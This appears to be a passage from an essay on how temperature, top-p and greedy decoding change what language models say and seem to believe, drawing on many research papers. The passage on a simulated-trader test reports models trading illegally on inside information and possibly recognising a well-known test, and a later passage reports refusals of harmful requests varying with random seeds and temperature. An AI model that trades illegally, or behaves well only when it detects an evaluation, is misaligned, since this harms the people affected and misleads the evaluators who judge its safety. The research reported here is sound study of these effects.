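The remaining reason to trust temperature 0 is repeatability, which often fails in practice. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large Qwen3 model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

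The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. A typical program calculates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, because 0.1 + 10^20 gets rounded to 10^20, but it calculates 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The logits for one person's question can therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service. This usually doesn't change the output, but it can reverse a near-tie. In the A/B example, rounding won't change the choice of A, but the five continuations after it are tied, so the load on the server could determine which weekday the customer reads.

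Such reversals have more chances to occur in long reasoning, and each can affect more of the text that follows. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation across the 12 was about 9 percentage points for accuracy on the AIME and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. For a comparable model without reasoning training, the figures were under 2 points and about 200 tokens. At one point where two runs split, the probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" in the first run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in the second, so greedy decoding chose different words and the reasoning diverged from there. With more precise arithmetic, the variation on the AIME almost disappeared.

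Engineers can also fix the order of the additions. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, LMSYS's own software, which also allows repeatable sampling above temperature 0. So the variation is not a fundamental objection to greedy decoding, though at a near-tie the repeatable answer still depends on which order the engineers happened to choose.

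Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, object to making identical text the goal at all. They distinguish it from a stable distribution over answers and from stable meaning. In the Feynman test, the wording split between "Queens" and "New York City", but the claims about his birthplace were consistent because Queens is part of New York City. Stable meaning seems to be the kind of stability that matters for a considered answer.

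### What "considered" would require

People usually call an answer considered if the person giving it has weighed reasons for and against it, would keep it after further thought, and stands by it. The first answer that comes to mind normally doesn't qualify, even if the person would give the same one every time.

Greedy decoding picks the token that the network has scored highest, and doesn't weigh reasons. Any weighing of reasons happened earlier, when the network computed the scores, and that computation would have been the same at any temperature. Beam search is a little closer to weighing reasons because it compares alternatives, but it ranks them by how probable the wording is, not by how good the reasons are.

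Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, give an example of what greedy decoding can miss. They asked PaLM-2 Large, a Google model without instruction training, whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. With greedy decoding, the model wrongly answered that he was born in an odd year. When they forced it to start with its fourth most probable first token and continued greedily from there, it answered "1964, an even year."

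The program used no random numbers in either case, but the second text stated the year first, so the network could use it when it reached "even". Wang and Zhou also measured the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at the point where the answer appeared. It was 0.12 for the greedy answer and 0.95 for the one that began with the year. Their method tries ten different first tokens, continues each greedily, and relies on the answers with the widest gaps. On a set of school mathematics problems, it raised accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2%. Current reasoning models write out their steps without such help, so their greedy text contains reasoning too, but this is due to the training and the written steps, not the temperature.

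The reinforcement-learning model that Zhang and colleagues studied wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the original model it was trained from. Inserting such reflective words into the original model's text by fixed rules did not reproduce the full improvement from training. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its AIME accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%. Also copying the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, about 4% of positions, raised it to 18.4%. With the same opening, using the original model's top token at those positions gave only 14.7%. So at the positions that mattered most, the original model's top token often did not lead to a good argument.

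Stability under reflection is also different from repeatability, because running the same calculation twice doesn't check it. Testing for stability means rephrasing the question, raising an objection or asking for a second attempt by another route, and seeing whether the answer stays the same. Joshi and colleagues report that models which look perfectly reliable in single deterministic runs often fail when someone paraphrases or reorders the prompt. Drawing several samples and checking whether they agree, as in majority voting, is a partial test, and it needs a temperature above zero so that the samples can take different routes. Temperature 0 can make tests that change the prompt easier to interpret, since a changed answer is then less likely to be due to chance.

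Endorsement is the hardest of the three to supply. The sampler fixes each token before the rest of the text exists, so the network never assesses the finished answer during greedy decoding. A model that writes out its reasoning can produce a draft, find a mistake in it and replace it, which at least resembles endorsing the final version. Changing the sampler settings can't settle whether this is endorsement, because that depends on whether a language model can endorse anything.

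An answer given after written reasoning is therefore more plausibly the model's considered answer than a bare answer at temperature 0, even if the sampler drew every token at random. Qwen3's developer, for example, recommends a temperature of 0.6 for the model's reasoning mode (*DoubtLess*, 2026). A shop that wanted the refund assistant's considered view would do better to let it reason through the returns policy at 0.6 than to ask for a single "Yes" or "No" at 0.

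## Whether changing temperature or top-p changes what was said

Suppose a shop raises its refund assistant's temperature from 0.6 to 1, and customers who ask the same question start getting different replies. Whether the assistant now says something different depends on what "said" means. The word can refer to the words used, their content (what they claim), or what somebody does by using them, such as asserting, refusing or promising.

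Different words can have nearly the same content, as in "Your order qualifies for a refund" and "You can get your money back on this order." Identical words can also perform different acts. "You'll have the money by Friday" is a promise if the shop commits itself to that date, and a prediction if the assistant is only estimating how long the bank will take. Herbold and Lemmerich require anyone who measures a model's uncertainty to first choose whether to measure it over wording or meaning. "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" and "It is Edinburgh" count as two outcomes by wording but one by meaning. They also treat the reader's interpretation as a separate source of uncertainty, which matters for acts because a customer can mistake a prediction for a promise.

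Temperature and top-p affect only which tokens the sampler picks, so with the same prompt they can't change the content or the act without changing the words. Different wording can easily express the same content. Philosophers disagree about whether software can assert or promise anything, but refusals and purchases have consequences either way, and researchers can count them.

### Separating the setting from the luck of the draw

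If two customers get different replies, one at temperature 1 and the other at temperature 2, the setting may not be the cause, because two replies sampled at the same temperature often differ too. To find out what the setting changed, we need to know what the system would have said at the other temperature with the same random numbers.

The Gumbel-max method makes this possible. The sampler gives each token a random number g_i, called noise, from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. It then picks the token with the largest value of

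z_i / T + g_i

This method chooses each token with exactly its softmax probability, so it is equivalent to ordinary sampling. It has the advantage of keeping the network's contribution (z), the temperature (T) and the randomness (g) as three separate numbers.

Suppose two tokens have logits 2 and 0, with noise of 0.1 for the first and 1.6 for the second. The token with the higher total, its logit divided by the temperature plus its noise, is chosen. At T = 1 the totals are 2.1 and 1.6, so the first token is chosen. At T = 2 they are 1.1 and 1.6, so the second is chosen. The noise is the same in both cases, so the temperature alone makes the difference. With this noise, the choice switches at a temperature of about 1.33.

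With these logits, moving from T = 1 to T = 2 while keeping the same noise changes the token in only 15% of draws, always from the first token to the second. Independent draws at the two temperatures give different tokens 32% of the time. But two independent draws at T = 1 already differ 21% of the time, so comparing independent draws mixes the effect of the setting with a lot of luck.

The meaning of "the same luck" depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers. It might use Gumbel noise, or it might use a single random number to pick a point on a line of probabilities. Suppose the refund assistant chose "escalate" at T = 1. With the same random numbers at T = 2, it would still have chosen "escalate" in 93% of cases if the sampler used Gumbel noise, but in only 35% if it used a point on a line, because the stretches for the four actions shift along the line as the temperature rises.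 Both samplers give each action the same probability at any given temperature.

In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out that how often a model produces each text doesn't determine what it would have produced in a particular case. Working that out also requires a specific account of the sampling mechanism. They chose Gumbel noise partly because it has long been used in research on human decisions. It is also a practical choice because, according to Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, already works this way. If a system uses that sampler and somebody saved the state of the random number generator, "what would it have said at T = 2?" has a definite answer.

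Ravfogel and colleagues also count any deterministic step of the sampler, such as top-k filtering, as part of the model's own computation, and treat only the noise as external. This is a convenient way to set up the mathematics, and they don't offer it as a theory of what the AI is, but it counts more as part of the model than the network-only view does.

### How one token redirects the rest

If a new setting changes the token at 1% of positions, about 87% of 200-token replies will contain at least one change. After the first change, the network continues a different text, so even the same sampling noise can produce different words.

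In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B Instruct write a short story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island, watches its treasure vanish, and realises that she has lost her crew and family for nothing. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence, which had no obvious bearing on the plot, and regenerated the rest with the same random noise. The new story matched the old one word for word until the captain first saw the island. Then Maeve wished for her lost love, who emerged from the mist, and the story ended happily.

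Such a replay is called a counterfactual because it gives the text that the system would have produced if one thing had been different. Chatzi and colleagues also replaced random tokens in answers to 2,000 user questions. Replaying the old noise gave text closer to the original than drawing new noise did, at every temperature they tried and also with top-p or top-k. They saved the random number generator's state at each step, because the edited text starts from a different position and replaying the seed alone wouldn't have worked.

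Ravfogel and colleagues inferred the noise from finished texts when nobody had recorded it. For each token in the text, their algorithm draws a winning total that fits the logits, draws lower totals for all the other candidate tokens, and subtracts the logits from these totals to get the noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so the result is a range of possibilities. In the two-token example, someone who knows only that the first token won at T = 1 can infer an 83% probability that it would also have won at T = 2.

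They used this to test edits to a network's weights. One edit was meant to make GPT-2 XL place the Louvre in Rome. In one sentence, the museum's founding in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre became a founding in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. The edit targeted only the city, but the date and founder also changed. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such drift in general to small differences in token choice that accumulate quickly.

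Later work has extended the method. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared different models using the same noise, so that none had better luck than the others, and needed up to 75% fewer samples. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers noise from a piece of student writing and replays it with a prompt that asks for a different score. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses the method to work out what a software agent would have done if the user had asked for something else.

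These researchers changed a word, a prompt or the weights, and the same replay also works for temperature. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) list the sampling strategy among the things one might change. But they warn that matching tokens can give the wrong answer about what an agent would do. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it faces a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. Replaying the noise from the first scene makes "2" more likely in the second, although the agent's first choice was cautious. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues therefore classify the act first (as cautious or bold, for instance), work out the counterfactual at that level, and then choose words that fit.

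### How far answers move

How much a setting can change an answer depends mainly on how evenly the network spreads probability across the possible answers. Suppose there are only two possible answers, each a single token. If their logits differ by 7, the leading answer has a probability of 99.9% at T = 1 and still 97% at T = 2. If they differ by 0.2, its probability is 55% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.1.

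Early research focused on averages, which can hide such changes. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave multiple-choice exams to nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with ten attempts at each question. They found no statistically significant change in overall accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1, although the wording varied more as temperature rose. Above 1, GPT-3.5's text soon became incoherent, and its accuracy fell to zero at about 1.6.

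On two of the ten exams they gave GPT-3.5, however, accuracy on individual questions differed significantly between temperatures while the average stayed about the same. Suppose a model sampled at T = 1 gives the right answer to one two-option question 60% of the time and to another 40% of the time. Greedy decoding would always get the first right and the second wrong. The average is 50% either way, but a student who asks only the second question would get the right answer 40% of the time with sampling and never with greedy decoding.

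In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) measured consistency directly by asking each general-knowledge question ten times and counting a question as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Consistent, T = 0.3 | Consistent, T = 0.7 | Consistent, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.3 | Accuracy, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
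| Llama 3 8B (no instruction training) | 53 | 25 | 11 | 59.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79 | 62 | 50 | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74 | 49 | 34 | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98 | 96 | 94 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 96 | 91 | 87 | 82.6 | 82.3 |

For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the share of consistent answers fell by 29 points while accuracy fell by only 3. The larger models hardly changed, even on questions they got wrong. Llama 3.3 70B gave a consistent wrong answer to 16% of the questions at T = 1, so its distribution could be concentrated on an incorrect answer.

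Models that reason in writing before they answer can still give stable final answers, even though they have many more tokens in which to diverge. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that DS-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, gave the same answer in all three samples at temperature 0.6 for 93% of the questions in one test, which had only 60 questions. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), increasing the temperature from 0.6 to 1 raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 75.4% to 76.0%, and that of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B from 34.0% to 38.1%.

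Temperature also seems to have little effect on models' opinions. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B choose repeatedly between pairs of countries, for example on which has the more interesting culture. They compared the resulting rankings at six temperatures from 0 to 1. A significant difference appeared in 8 of 150 comparisons, about as many as their test would produce by chance. Changing the task, say from a news article to a Reddit post, made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons. A 2025 EMNLP paper that tested the moral reasoning of models playing a teacher also found that temperature had little influence.

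Acts give the largest effects, though only for some models. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, used a published test in which a model works as a simulated trader and can trade illegally on inside information. They ran seven models 300 times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, with top-p switched off. The results for six of them were as follows:

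| Model | How often it traded illegally |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at T = 0, 53.3% at T = 0.6, then lower |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at T = 0, about 30% from T = 0.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 59% to 76%, falling slightly as T rose |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | about 0% throughout |

Repeated runs at a fixed temperature varied by 3 to 10 points, so noise can't explain DeepSeek's rise of 48 points. More than half of Qwen's rise came between temperatures of 0 and 0.3, so even a modest temperature mattered. The zeros are harder to interpret because, as Libert and colleagues point out, those three models may have firm dispositions against insider trading or may have learned to recognise a well-known test. Rewording the scenario could matter more than changing the temperature. At T = 0.7, Llama 3.3 70B traded illegally in 0% to 88.7% of runs, depending on details such as the company's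 name.

Refusals show the same contrast between settled and divided cases. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models at four temperatures, with five random seeds each. A second model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label varied between seeds rose from 5.1% at T = 0 to 23.6% at T = 1. Some of this variation comes from inconsistent labelling and, at T = 0, from rounding.

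For the same Llama model, Larsen found that 89% of requests for copyrighted text produced unstable decisions, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. Larsen suggests that training gave clear guidance on self-harm but less on copyright. Higher temperature didn't simply make the models more compliant. Full compliance across the four models was lowest at T = 1, possibly because some replies were less coherent.

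At extreme settings, a model may stop performing the requested task. *Beacon* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B had to choose between two responses by writing only "A" or "B", their accuracy at T = 2 fell well below 50%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the models had probably stopped producing valid choices rather than switched to the opposite opinion. Mixtral 8×7B kept its accuracy.

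### Statements that top-p rules out

Most of these experiments varied the temperature and left top-p or top-k fixed, but those settings have a different kind of effect. Lowering the refund assistant's temperature makes it less likely to deny a refund as its next action, while a top-p of 0.95 at T = 1 makes a denial impossible.

Chatzi and colleagues implement top-p and top-k in the Gumbel-max method by choosing only among the tokens that remain after the cutoff. In the two-token example at T = 2, the second token was chosen because of its noise of 1.6. The first token has a probability of 0.73, so a top-p of 0.7 removes the second, which then couldn't be chosen even with a noise of 100.

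Top-p discards tokens that together hold at most 1 − p of the probability, so a setting of 0.95 never removes more than 5% at any step. Top-k has no such limit. Suppose "Yes" and "Sure" have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.20, and five ways to begin a refusal have 0.11 each. A refusal is the more likely reply, at 55%, but a k of 2 removes every way to begin one. Real systems normally use a much larger k, so such a case is unlikely.

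Small removals add up over a long text. In Aboulalaâ's example, where implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each of 500 steps, removing them rules out texts that together held nearly all of the probability. Many of these texts differ from a surviving one by a single odd word, so top-p limits wording severely but content much less. An assistant that can't choose "deny" can still escalate the case and then write that the request will probably fail. To rule out a claim completely, the cut-off has to remove every way of making it.

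Truncation also does not reliably correct a bias in the tokens that remain. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can pick numbers at random when asked to. Their choices were badly skewed, and no setting fixed this in tests of top-p from 0.1 to 1, top-k from 10 to 10,000, and temperatures up to 10.

### Whether a rare statement was ever the system's view

An operator might reply that top-p only removes mistakes, and that if the assistant denies a refund only once in fifty conversations, the denial was never its view. The usual justification for truncation supports this. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (Noarov, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) explains that people use these rules because they assume that the true distribution has few plausible tokens and that the network's small probabilities are unreliable noise.

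Dismissing a rare output as an accident is plausible for a token that makes no sense in context, but it has problems as a general rule. Even a good long sentence is rare in its exact wording, so the operator has to count how often the assistant expresses the content in any wording. How rare the content is also depends on the setting. In the insider-trading test, DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in about one run in twenty at T = 0 and in more than half at T = 0.6. An operator who had tested it only at T = 0 might have dismissed the trade as an accident, and would have been wrong about how the same weights behave at T = 0.6.

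The reply becomes more convincing as the temperature rises. At very high temperatures, z_i / T is close to zero for every token, so the noise almost entirely determines which token is chosen. If such a system produced "refund denied", there would be little reason to treat it as anyone's view. At T = 1, by contrast, the refusal's one-in-fifty chance comes from the network's scores.

Even if the reply is right about views, it doesn't apply to acts. If the assistant denies a customer a refund, it has refused that customer, whatever the other 49 customers read. Pinhanez and colleagues note that people may tolerate occasional bad language from a chatbot, but that a single case of encouraging someone to end their life is unacceptable.

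## Whether changing the temperature changes what a model believes

Suppose the two tokens in the earlier example, with logits 2 and 0, are "Yes" and "No" in reply to a question. The model then answers "Yes" 88% of the time at T = 1 and 98% of the time at T = 0.5. It may be equally sure of its answer at both temperatures and only answer more consistently at the lower one.

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models usually mean it literally. Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that models have credences, and they doubt, partly because of temperature, that current methods could measure them.

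### From tokens to a credence

A network assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas a credence concerns a claim, so anyone who wants to infer one from the other needs a rule. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle and consider three, all for a prompt that asks the model to affirm or deny a claim:

- **Simple:** the credence is the probability of the token "Yes".
- **Additive:** the credence is the combined probability of "Yes" and every token that means the same.
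- **Normalised:** the credence is the additive total divided by the combined probability of all tokens that mean yes or no.

Their example is the question of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Suppose the probabilities for the first token at T = 1 are 0.55 for "Yes", 0.15 for "Absolutely", 0.15 for "No", 0.10 for "Probably" and 0.05 for "Basingstoke". The rules then give these credences:

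| Rule | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Additive | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Normalised | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Keeling and Street reject all three rules. The simple rule ignores "Absolutely". The additive rule includes it, but the credences for yes and no add up to only 0.85 at T = 1. The normalised rule fixes this by dropping "Basingstoke" and "Probably". Dropping "Basingstoke" is reasonable, but "Probably" expresses a real attitude to the claim. Adding it back is hard because the chance of choosing the word and the confidence it expresses are on different scales. Rewording the question can also change all the numbers, and no wording is more correct than the others.

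A further problem is that temperature and top-p both change every row of the table. A top-p of 0.5 leaves only "Yes", so all three rules give a credence of 1. Keeling and Street reason that if a model has credences, they are in its weights, so a measurement that depends on the user's settings is unreliable. They recommend using the temperature from training, which is typically 1, and a top-p of 1, which removes nothing. These settings avoid a distortion, but Keeling and Street add that nobody has yet explained why the frequencies of a model's answers should match its credences even then.

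Changing the temperature can even move a credence from above one half to below it. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes which token is most probable. But the most probable meaning can still change when several tokens share a meaning. If "Yes" and "Sure" each have a probability of 0.3 and "No" has 0.4, the normalised rule gives the affirmative answer a credence of 0.60 at T = 1 and 0.39 at T = 0.25.

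### The case for temperature 1

Pre-training penalises a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies. If "Yes" follows a certain text 88% of the time, a network that gives it 88% has an average penalty of 0.37, and one that gives it 98% has an average penalty of 0.49. Reading the probabilities at a temperature other than 1 loses some of the match that training produced.

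*On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) proves that, by the same measure, plain sampling at temperature 1 is optimal for every true distribution. Any other temperature is optimal only if the true distribution is uniform or deterministic. Plain sampling is no longer optimal for every true distribution if the goal is to match short runs of tokens. But someone measuring credences wants something close to reproducing the distribution, and temperature 1 is optimal for that.

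Calibration provides further evidence. A model is calibrated if, for instance, it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question at T = 1, grouped them by meaning, and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests with mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Base models, which have had no post-training, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence, even if they had under a billion parameters.

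Their explanation is that a miscalibrated network could easily be improved. If it was 70% confident on questions it got right only 60% of the time, making every wording of its most likely answer a little less probable would have reduced its penalty. Training should have found that change, provided the network can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. This partly supplies the mechanism that Keeling and Street found missing. However, it explains why the frequencies match the model's accuracy, which is not quite the same as matching its credences.

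Keeling and Street suppose that a model's credences are in its weights. If so, building a temperature into the last layer's weights might seem to change the credences, even though everything the network computes before that layer stays the same. A defender of temperature 1 can still appeal to the scale that training produced, but most models people use have also been through post-training, which changes the weights again.

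### Post-training and fitted temperatures

Reinforcement learning rewards the network for good replies, not for matching frequencies. Suppose "Yes" is right for 73% of a certain kind of question, and the network can't tell which ones. If it answers "Yes" at random 73% of the time, it is right 61% of the time, but if it always answers "Yes", it is right 73% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 1, although the evidence is no stronger. The probability at T = 1 then shows how strongly training has favoured a reply, and it may be a poor guide to confidence.

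Nakkiran and colleagues found that models with post-training were often overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, the base model and a version trained on example replies were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between replies. Written reasoning could make models underconfident. When base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was too small to reflect that accuracy.

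The effect of post-training was known earlier, and the usual reference is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Nakkiran and colleagues cite it as evidence that base models have calibrated next-token probabilities, and Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, as evidence that calibration often gets worse after post-training.

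A common remedy, called temperature scaling, is to choose a new temperature. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used such a parameter in 1958 to test whether probabilities were too extreme or not extreme enough. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularized it, reporting that newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, and that temperature scaling was often the most effective fix. Fitting the temperature means finding the value that gives the highest overall probability to the correct answers on a set of questions with known answers. In the opening example, if "Yes" is right for only 73% of questions with a logit gap of 2, the fitted temperature is 2, because that reduces the gap to 1 and the probability to 73%.

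Lamb and colleagues tested this on three post-trained models with seven or eight billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. A fitted temperature generally gave better results than 1 or 0.5, the fixed values used in earlier research. For Qwen2.5 on a reading-comprehension test, they compared right and wrong answers using a measure of uncertainty based on these groups. The right answer scored as more certain in 57% of pairs at T = 1, 67% at 0.5 and 78% at the fitted temperature. Guessing would give 50%.

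The fitted temperature depends on the questions used to fit it, which is a problem for the reading these results might suggest, that it and not 1 reveals what the model believes. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes the fitted value as highly specific to its dataset, so on that reading the same model would have different credences depending on which test a researcher had used. Mattei and Loureiro point out that in the extreme case where the model gets every question in the set right, the best temperature is zero, which would make it certain of everything. Temperature is also a limited tool. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested how well models' outputs could follow a given distribution. Retraining did better than temperature on ten of twelve models, even when the researchers picked the best temperature for each prompt afterwards.

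A more basic problem is that calibration measures how confident a model should be. If a person is 98% sure of claims that turn out true 73% of the time, we call that person overconfident rather than saying their real credence was 73% all along. Similarly, a fitted temperature is useful for correcting a model's confidence based on its record, but it doesn't uncover a hidden belief. So calibration research doesn't refute the recommendation to use temperature 1, though it does remove one reason for trusting the temperature 1 reading in a post-trained model.

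### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers can also look for belief in places other than token probabilities. They can count how often a model gives each answer, ask it how confident it is, or train a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations and predicts, for instance, whether an answer is correct. Temperature affects these kinds of evidence differently:

| Evidence | Direct effect of temperature, with the same text so far | Effect through sampled text |
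|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Changes the probabilities but not the logits behind them | Yes |
| Sampled frequencies | Changes how often each answer appears | Yes |
| Stated confidence | Changes how often the sampler picks each number | Yes |
| Internal representations | None | Yes |

Temperature's direct effect on token probabilities is reversible. Anyone who knows the temperature T and has all the probabilities can raise each one to the power T and rescale to recover the distribution at T = 1. Top-p can't be reversed this way because it sets the probability of every discarded token to zero.

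Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested an eight-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. They sampled ten answers to each of 296 questions at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2. As the temperature rose, the share of answers that agreed with the most common one fell from 66% to 30%, but the model's average stated confidence stayed near 50%. Its accuracy stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6. Someone who inferred the model's beliefs from how often it gave each answer would therefore conclude that raising the temperature made it much less sure, even though its stated confidence barely changed.

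The stated confidence was stable, but it was too high. When the model stated 93% confidence, its forecasts were right only 70% of the time. A probe did better, with an average calibration error of 4.4 percentage points compared with 9.3 for stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues used the probe only on text sampled at T = 1, so they didn't measure how its readings vary with temperature. If the text is the same, temperature can't change the readings, because the network computes its activations before the sampler acts. However, Keeling and Street warn that the internal states a probe reads could help to predict whether a claim is true without being beliefs. For example, they could be desires that happen to correlate with the truth.

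Researchers also disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are the better guide. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which one does better can depend on how researchers compare them, even for the same answers.

A change in temperature can look like a change of opinion. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that..." and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. With greedy decoding, the models gave higher numbers when the statement was true, so their own knowledge affected their estimates of someone else's confidence. At temperature 1, GPT-4o's average answer was about 20 points lower, but a gap of 11.4 points between true and false statements remained. The comparison of the two settings covered only three OpenAI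 models, all now outdated.

The 20-point drop could occur without any change in GPT-4o's view. If a model gives "80" a probability of 0.6 and "30" a probability of 0.4, greedy decoding returns 80, but answers sampled at temperature 1 average 60.

Temperature can have a larger effect indirectly, through the text a model samples before it gives an estimate. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, such as whether a player in a game of hidden roles was the werewolf. They then sampled several probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. All the sampling was at temperature 1, so the experiment doesn't show how much another setting would change the estimates. But temperature affects which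 reasoning the model writes, and can therefore affect the estimate that follows.

Sarfati and colleagues found that reasoning had less influence in a larger forecasting model. When they forced the model to answer immediately, it gave the answer it usually reached by reasoning on 67% of the questions and stated almost the same confidence. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding, because Smolin and Wilder measured variation within a single case, while Sarfati and colleagues compared stated confidence across questions, some much harder than others.

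### Belief, expression or readiness to commit

Whether the move from 88% to 98% is a change of belief depends partly on what a belief is. On a representational account, a belief is an internal state that stands for a claim and helps guide reasoning and action. Keeling and Street similarly treat credences as real mental states that help cause behaviour. On the representational account, the belief doesn't change, because the network's internal states and the logit gap of 2 are the same at both temperatures.

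On a dispositional account, a belief is a set of tendencies to say, do and infer certain things. Lowering the temperature has increased the tendency to answer "Yes", so someone who regards the AI as the network plus its sampler could say that its belief is stronger. On the network-only view, that tendency belongs to a larger system. But the many tendencies that make up a belief are normally related to its subject. A person who became surer that Fincher directed *Fight Club* might answer other questions about Fincher differently, but not questions about the boiling point of water. Lowering the temperature, by contrast, makes answers on every subject more consistent.

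A change of belief can be general. People who learn that their memory is failing, for example, may lose confidence in almost everything they remember. But they would also report lower confidence if asked, while the forecasting model's stated confidence hardly changed as the temperature rose.

Interpretivists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder turned this into a test. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including screening for kidney disease. Some questions asked for estimates, and others for decisions or bets. They then assumed that one number, z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a decision between acting and not acting, the formula was

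log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z

where a and b depend on the type of decision. For the most capable models, this predicted answers that the researchers had held back, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time.

The formula separates a belief from the readiness to act on it. If the decision is a single token with two options, the log-odds of acting at T = 1 are the logit gap between them. Sampling at temperature T divides that gap by T, so a becomes a/T and b becomes b/T, while z, the log-odds of the belief, stays the same. With a = 0 and b = 2, a belief of 73% (z = 1) gives a gap of 2. The model then answers "Yes" 88% of the time at T = 1 and 98% at T = 0.5, though its belief is 73% in both cases. Smolin and Wilder didn't test this, since they collected every answer at temperature 1.

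A single yes-or-no question can't establish that the belief is 73%, because a belief of 88% with b = 1 would produce the same answers at T = 1. Offering the model bets at different odds would help distinguish a change of belief from a change of readiness. If the model's belief had strengthened, it would start accepting bets at worse odds. If only the temperature had fallen, it would still switch between accepting and refusing at the same odds, but more sharply.

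Some effects of temperature change only the wording, as when a lower temperature replaces "Absolutely" with "Yes". *Express Your Doubts* (2025) attributes the split in probability between such wordings to manner of speaking. "Yes" and "No" are different claims, so the move from 88% to 98% is better described as the model committing more readily to the leading answer. A person who is 88% sure and must choose one answer has good reason to say "Yes" every time.

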